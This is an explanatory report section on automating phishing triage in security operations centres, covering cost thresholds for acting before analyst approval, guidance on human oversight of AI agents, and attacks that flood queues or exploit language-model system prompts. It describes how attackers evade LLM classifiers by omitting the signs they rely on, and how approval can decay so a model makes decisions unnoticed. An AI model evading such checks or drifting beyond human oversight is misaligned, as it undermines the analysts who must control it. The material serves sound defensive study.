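Let p be the probability that an attacker has her password, D the damage an attacker would do on average during the wait, and W the cost of wrongly disabling the account until the review. The analyst spends the same time and makes the same decision either way, so those costs cancel out. Waiting costs p·D and acting first costs (1−p)·W. Acting first is therefore better when:

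p > W / (W + D)

In the invented example from the section on thresholds, one unit is 15 minutes of an analyst's work and a successful attack causes a loss of 1,000 units. If an attacker with the password has a 10% chance of completing the attack within the hour, D is 100. Wrongly disabling the account takes up an hour of the employee's time and half an hour of the help desk's, so W is 6. The software should act first whenever p is above 5.7%. If p is 50%, the expected loss is 50 units from waiting and 3 from acting first.

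A faster analyst raises this threshold. If approval took five minutes and the attacker was equally likely to strike at any time in the hour, D would fall to about 8 and W only to about 2.3, because the help desk would still have to restore the account. Acting first would then be better only above about 22%. But an attacker who uses stolen passwords automatically might strike within the first few minutes, and a five-minute wait would then be almost as bad as an hour's.

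The case for acting before an analyst approves is stronger at night, when approval may take until morning. The delay gives the attacker more time, and the employee probably isn't working.

For an account that runs the payroll on payday, where an hour's interruption costs 400, the software should act first only when p is above 80%. At 50%, the expected cost is 50 for waiting for the analyst and 200 for disabling the account. The SOC could choose a milder action, such as ending the account's open sessions and requiring a new password. This might lock out the attacker while taking only a few minutes of the owner's time, which lowers W and makes acting first reasonable at a much lower probability.

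Letting software act before an analyst reviews the decision works only if the review actually happens and can undo most of the harm. For the same reason, software that acts alone should quarantine messages instead of permanently deleting them.

### Who is targeted and how persuasive the email is

The damage done while an email waits for an analyst is roughly the number of people who have it, multiplied by the share who fall for it in that time and by the average harm when one of them does. Persuasive writing raises the share, and targeting people with access to money or sensitive systems raises the harm.

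Suppose one email has reached 100 employees, of whom 2% will fall for it in the next hour. Another has reached ten people in the finance department, of whom 8% will fall for it, and each of their accounts is worth five times as much to an attacker. The analyst should look at the second email first, because it will do twice as much damage in that hour.

*Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) describes an early attempt to measure how persuasive phishing emails are, so that the response team could deal with the most successful attacks first. The study used more than 81,000 emails that customers of a large European financial organisation had reported in 2018, and aimed to predict how many clicks a known phishing email would attract.

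The researchers looked for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. A threat to restrict an account within 48 hours, for instance, uses scarcity. They labelled 99 emails by hand and trained a model to find words associated with each principle in the remaining emails. Emails with more of these words tended to receive more clicks.

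That result is based on only 40 distinct emails with recorded clicks. The organisation could count visits only when a fake site loaded something, such as a logo, from the organisation's servers. The researchers also didn't know how many people had received each email, so some may have got more clicks only because attackers sent them to more people. The emails predate current language models, so a count of such words may separate strong attacks from weak ones less well today.

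Van der Heijden and Allodi did not study who was targeted, because an organisation generally knows little about which of its customers receive phishing emails. A company's SOC, however, can look up each recipient's job and access. But disabling an important account may also do more harm. If a target's importance doubles both D and W, the threshold for acting first stays the same, while the harm from either mistake doubles. For such accounts, a SOC gains most by getting an analyst to the case sooner.

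Of the 38 campaigns the study identified, ten lasted about a day or less and 24 lasted more than 100 days. Waiting an hour to block a domain takes up a much larger share of a one-day campaign than of one that lasts months. Most of the emails arrived during working hours, especially between 9 and 11 a.m., so a SOC that wants fast approvals should have analysts available then.

### What practitioners would delegate

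Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. Most were happy to use language models to write reports and summarise threat intelligence, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. For triage, most preferred a tool that assists analysts to one that replaces them.

Participants saw phishing detection as a special case because they felt traditional methods had reached their limit. One analyst's SOC had built a tool to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and the analyst was pleasantly surprised by the results. But participants had also seen models flag messages as malicious because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. If software removed such messages automatically, the errors would mostly affect suppliers and customers who write in a second language.

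Two analysts disagreed about automatic containment. One considered it too risky. The other thought delay was the greater danger, and said that an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The worked example supports automatic containment for an ordinary account, but not for one used to run the payroll.

Managers emphasised automation more than analysts did. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees said the SOC already used a language model in parts of its incident response, such as triaging alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Another security chief asked whether the analyst, the managers or the vendor would be responsible if a model's mistake led to a ransomware attack.

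These interviews record opinions, mostly from people in Western Europe who had chosen to take part in a study of language models, so they don't show which decisions software makes well. But they suggest a useful alternative to approving each action. One analyst's SOC releases a playbook, a set of instructions for responding to a type of incident, only after at least two people have approved it. Software could then follow the playbook without asking again, and people would have decided before the attack, when they had time to think, what harm was acceptable.

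### Official guidance on approval

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, and its international partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It covers AI agents in general, meaning systems that can plan and act without waiting for a person. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems, letting data leave the network or deleting critical records. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the guidance also asks for meaningful human oversight of irreversible actions. In its announcement, ASD (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

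ASD (2026) repeated much of this in its July advice on using AI to improve cyber security. It recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and said organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy or wider permissions.

In December 2025, the American standards agency NIST published a preliminary draft of related guidance, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Farmer and Abutouq, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser, say that the draft emphasises human oversight of actions involving AI. NIST is still reviewing public comments on it, according to the agency's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses a newer name for the project.

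This advice supports setting limits by consequence, but a SOC still has to decide which phishing responses count as high-impact. Permanently deleting a message from every mailbox probably does, while quarantining one message probably doesn't. Disabling an ordinary employee's account is harder to classify, because it is sensitive but easy to reverse, and leaving the account open for an hour can also have a high impact.

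### When approval becomes a formality

A person who approves one correct request after another may stop checking them. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people "skip the review, because it's easier", and that the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Other participants said that time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of responsibility make this more likely. Waiting for an approval that nobody considers still gives the attacker extra time, and the approval leaves a record suggesting that a person made the decision.

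A SOC can reduce this risk by asking for approval only when a wrong action would be rare but very costly. Suppose 80% of requests for an irreversible action are correct, approval takes an hour, and a missed attack costs 1,000. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict confirmed 88% of the attacks it flagged and rejected 46% of its planted false alarms. At those rates, approval costs about 167 per request in analyst time, damage from attacks during the wait, and attacks that analysts wrongly dismiss. The losses it avoids by preventing wrong actions average about 5 per request if a wrong action costs 50, and 460 if it costs 5,000. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about 1,800.

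When analysts approve requests carelessly, a wrong action must cost much more before asking them is worthwhile. If they approved 95% of requests, whether right or wrong, it would have to cost about 11,700.

If only disruptive actions need approval, analysts also have time to check each one properly. If six of the 120 flagged reports in the running example lead to a request to disable an important account or block a widely used service, analysts can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half. Checking all 120 at that rate would take 30 hours.

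Even then, a SOC can't tell from a high approval rate whether the software is accurate or the analysts have stopped checking. It could find out by occasionally planting a wrong request that does nothing if approved. Analysts as careful as those in Bono's trial would reject about nine out of 20 planted requests. If they rejected only one or two, the approval step would add delay but very little protection.

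## When attackers flood or mislead the triage system

A SOC can check software's scores only against past mail, and attackers can change what they send. Suppose 500 of last month's reports scored about 1%, and five were malicious. The score was accurate, and under the invented costs the software was right to close them. If this month brings similar reports plus 20 malicious emails of a new kind that also score 1%, 25 of the 520 reports are malicious, or 4.8%. The software still closes the whole group, although analysts should now read it because 4.8% is well inside the review band.

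Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, argue that if a SOC always inspects alerts in a fixed order, a determined attacker can stick to attacks that analysts rarely reach. Systems that learn when to defer decisions are also vulnerable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, found that small changes to the input could send cases to the wrong decision-maker or overload a particular one, though they tested on general benchmarks, not phishing emails.

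### How a flood builds a backlog

Suppose two analysts can each review four emails an hour, and software normally sends them six an hour in total. An attacker then sends a wave of crude phishing that adds ten flagged emails an hour for four hours. Sixteen emails now arrive each hour and the analysts finish eight, so the backlog reaches 32 by the end of the wave. A targeted email that arrives at that point waits four hours. After the wave, the backlog shrinks by only two emails an hour, so clearing it takes another 16 working hours.

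The wave doesn't have to be large. Participants at the logistics company reported 9.4% of simulated phishing emails, and at that rate about 425 delivered emails would produce the 40 extra reports.

A fixed escalation rule lets this happen because it sends the same kinds of email to analysts no matter how long the queue is. The resolve-benign protocol is especially vulnerable because analysts have to confirm every "malicious" verdict, including the obvious ones. Under the review band, software would remove obvious phishing without an analyst's confirmation.

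Raising the review cost R as the queue grows, as in the earlier section on thresholds, would keep the backlog down but wouldn't fully protect the targeted email. When R rises from 1 to 10, the lowest score that goes to an analyst rises from 2.3% to 3.4%. An email scored at 3% would go to an analyst on a quiet day, but software would close it during the flood.

### Floods that have happened

The best-documented floods target an employee's inbox. MITRE's *Email Bombing* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who bury a person's legitimate messages, including security alerts, under hundreds or thousands of others. The criminal group Storm-1811 sent victims large volumes of harmless spam, then posed as IT support and offered to fix the problem. Security Magazine's *New research identifies, analyzes an email bombing attack* (2025) describes a February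 2025 case in which one user received more than 150 emails in under five minutes.

There is less evidence of attackers deliberately flooding a SOC's queue. An article in The Hacker News claims that red-team exercises (authorised mock attacks) and incident reports have documented mass phishing timed to hide a targeted email, but it doesn't identify any of them there. The article also promotes AI investigation agents as the answer. The tactic is plausible, because decoys cost almost nothing to send and each report takes up an analyst's time.

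An ordinary campaign can have the same effect without any such plan. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August that impersonated executives and asked finance staff to pay fake invoices. If one company received 10,000 of them and employees reported 9.4%, analysts would have 940 reports to read. At 15 minutes each, they would spend 235 hours on essentially one attack.

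### RADAMS and the cost of hiding alerts

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who deliberately floods an industrial plant's control room with a mix of real attacks and feints, which exist only to set off alerts. An operator inspects one alert at a time. New alerts can lead the operator to abandon an unfinished inspection, and stress slows the work once too many arrive.

RADAMS is meant to protect the operator's concentration. Each time the operator starts on an alert, it mutes up to three of the next ones, for instance by showing them in a pale colour without sound. It learns by trial and error how many to mute, based on the source and apparent seriousness of the current alert. The muted alerts stay in the queue for later.

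In simulation, this reduced the expected cost of the attack by 16% to 20%, depending on the kind of alert. The best strategy in the main test was always to mute three alerts, the most the system allowed.

A muted alert may be a real attack. The number muted depends on the alert the operator is already reading, so a serious attack that arrives next is muted along with the feints. The simulation charged $300 for any alert without a complete response, real or feint, and paid $100 or $500 for identifying a real attack. Counting the lost reward, overlooking an attack was at most about 2.7 times as costly as leaving a feint unread. The difference may be much larger in phishing triage, where leaving a harmless email unread does almost no harm but missing an attack may do a great deal. When Huang and Zhu raised the penalty for incomplete responses, the best strategy muted fewer alerts after a low-priority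 one but still muted three after a high-priority one.

A simplified version of their model shows when muting helps. Suppose the operator drops the current alert whenever a new one becomes noticeable. If alerts arrive at random, and on average x of them arrive in the time one inspection needs, the chance of finishing with m alerts muted is:

P = e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵐ/m!)

But the operator then starts work on only one in every m + 1 alerts, so the share of all alerts that get a full inspection is P/(m + 1).

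| Alerts arriving per inspection (x) | Alerts muted (m) | Inspections finished | Share of all alerts fully inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 65% | 16% |

Muting three alerts lets the operator finish most inspections, but it increases the total number finished only when alerts arrive much faster than the operator can handle them. Even then, most alerts don't get a full inspection.

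The results probably don't apply well to reported email. Alerts in the simulation arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and an analyst halfway through a 15-minute investigation doesn't have to drop it when another report arrives. Turning off notifications might give much of the same benefit. RADAMS also gave no improvement when feints took few resources to produce and made up more than 80% of the attacker's activity, which is roughly what a flood of decoy phishing would look like.

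### One model, ten system prompts

Attackers can also get an email past triage by exploiting how the software reaches its verdict. A language model's verdict depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any email. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten system prompts each on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. The models decided whether an email assistant should follow a link or block it, producing 220,000 decisions in total.

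The miss rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, varied most with the prompt. It missed under 1% of the phishing with a prompt that put security first and 97% with one that told it to work efficiently for a busy boss. Of the 120 attacks in the running example, it would miss about one with the first prompt and 116 with the second. Much of this difference is a change in the threshold for blocking, because the security-first prompt also made the model block more than 80% of legitimate emails. On average, the 11 models missed 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of legitimate mail with the security-first prompt, and missed 55% and blocked 26% with the efficiency prompt.

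Litvak then prompted models to rely mainly on one sign of phishing. GPT-4o-mini performed better on the test emails with these prompts, catching 93.7% of attacks and wrongly blocking only 3.8% of legitimate emails. But attackers can control that sign, and the model caught only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails that lacked it. If every attacker in the running example left out that sign, missed attacks would rise from about 8 to 84.

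The prompt's results also depended on the legitimate mail in the test, nearly all of which lacked the sign. When Litvak tried 100 harmless emails with the sign, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. Real business mail often has the sign, so a SOC that relied on the 3.8% figure could get far more false alarms than it expected.

Across all models, a plain prompt that didn't mention the sign caught 81% of the 73 emails, compared with 43% for the specialised prompt. The models that followed the specialised prompt usually described the email correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, so an analyst who checked only whether the explanation fitted the email might not notice the mistake.

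Microsoft's triage agent could have a similar problem with the lessons analysts teach it. After the lesson about accepting shared files only from one named provider, it might start to treat that provider's name as evidence that an email is safe.

A prompt that works well with one model can work badly with another. Litvak added an instruction to block an email if anything else looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the 73 difficult emails and wrongly blocked 8% of legitimate mail. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, caught 96% of the difficult emails but wrongly blocked 68% of legitimate mail.

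Litvak also argues that prompts alone can't solve the problem, because most of the ten hardest emails still got through when he retested them on three models with the improved prompt. That test is weak evidence, since he had picked those emails for having already fooled the same models with the same prompt. But the argument is sound. An email's text can't show who controls a web address or whether the company knows the sender, so the software needs to look these up.

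The exact rates may not apply to a SOC, because the emails were synthetic, the models had no look-up tools, and the study left out slower reasoning models. More broadly, a measured miss rate holds only for the configuration tested. Tsegai and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent's success at triaging general security alerts depends on how its reasoning is organised. A SOC should therefore measure misses and false alarms again whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the saved lessons. The test set should include attacks that lack the signs the software relies on and harmless emails that have them.

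### Four defences

If software could group duplicate reports and reduce the 40 decoys in the queue example to five groups, analysts would have 29 cases to read in four hours and time for 32, so no backlog would form. Grouping by sender is too simple, because it would have left at least 107 groups in the February 2025 case, where 150 emails came from 107 domains. Grouping too loosely is more dangerous, because a targeted email could end up in a group of decoys and get the same verdict. Software should also avoid ranking groups by size alone, since a targeted attack may produce only one report. The Hacker News criticises simple grouping but offers no test of it.

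Analysts could reserve capacity for high-value targets by always taking the next report about an email to the finance department, senior managers or system administrators before returning to the main queue. In the example, a targeted email to one of these people would wait up to about 15 minutes instead of four hours, provided no other priority report was ahead of it. But attackers can flood the priority group too. Gandhi (2025), in *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, lists executives and finance staff among the people email bombs can seriously affect. Limiting how many similar reports from one person get priority would help. The benefit described here is calculated, so a SOC would need to test it on its own queue.

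If the SOC picks closed emails for review at random, senders can't predict which ones analysts will read. With the sample of 88 in 880 suggested earlier, an email that one person reports has a 10% chance of review. If ten people report copies separately, analysts have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Random checks are therefore useful against campaigns but weak against a single targeted email.

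This defence has the most experimental support, though only from simulations of network intrusion and card fraud. Tong and colleagues trained a policy that varies which alerts analysts inspect, and tested it against an attacker who knew the policy but not which alerts it would pick next. On intrusion alerts, losses were about half those from dividing inspections evenly among alert types. Even division, in turn, did much better than a fixed priority order. Part of the policy's gain came from adjusting to the current mix of alerts rather than from randomness. In the fraud test, another method did 8% better when the attacker simply chose the most damaging attacks and the defender could check few alerts.

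A SOC can set a fallback rule in advance for what will change when volume or errors jump. Volume gives an earlier warning than errors. If six escalations an hour is normal and they arrive independently, 12 or more would arrive by chance in about 2% of hours. A trigger set at 12 would have about an 87% chance of going off in the first hour of the example flood.

A rise in misses takes longer to detect, because analysts find misses only through the random sample. In the running example, they would normally confirm about two missed attacks a week. A trigger set at five or more confirmed misses a week would go off by chance about one week in 19, and would detect a tripling of the miss rate within a week about 70% of the time.

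Microsoft sells something close to a volume trigger. Defender tracks how much mail arrives from different sources over time and sends suspected email bombs to the junk folder. Gandhi reports that it blocked 20,000 to 30,000 such emails a day across 200 to 300 users, but gives no rate of misses or false alarms. Microsoft has also added an alert for high-volume floods and another for fake IT support contact that follows a flood. A customer commented under Gandhi's post that a fake-support alert arrived eight hours after the attack. These tools protect inboxes, and the blocking figures don't show whether a fallback rule would protect a SOC's queue.

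When the trigger goes off, the SOC could group similar reports, bring in extra staff and stop sending automatic "no threat found" replies. If the trigger was a rise in misses, the SOC should also stop software from closing the affected kind of email until analysts have checked a sample. Attackers may set off the trigger on purpose, and their targeted email could be in the backlog, so the SOC shouldn't clear it by letting software close the reports analysts haven't reached.
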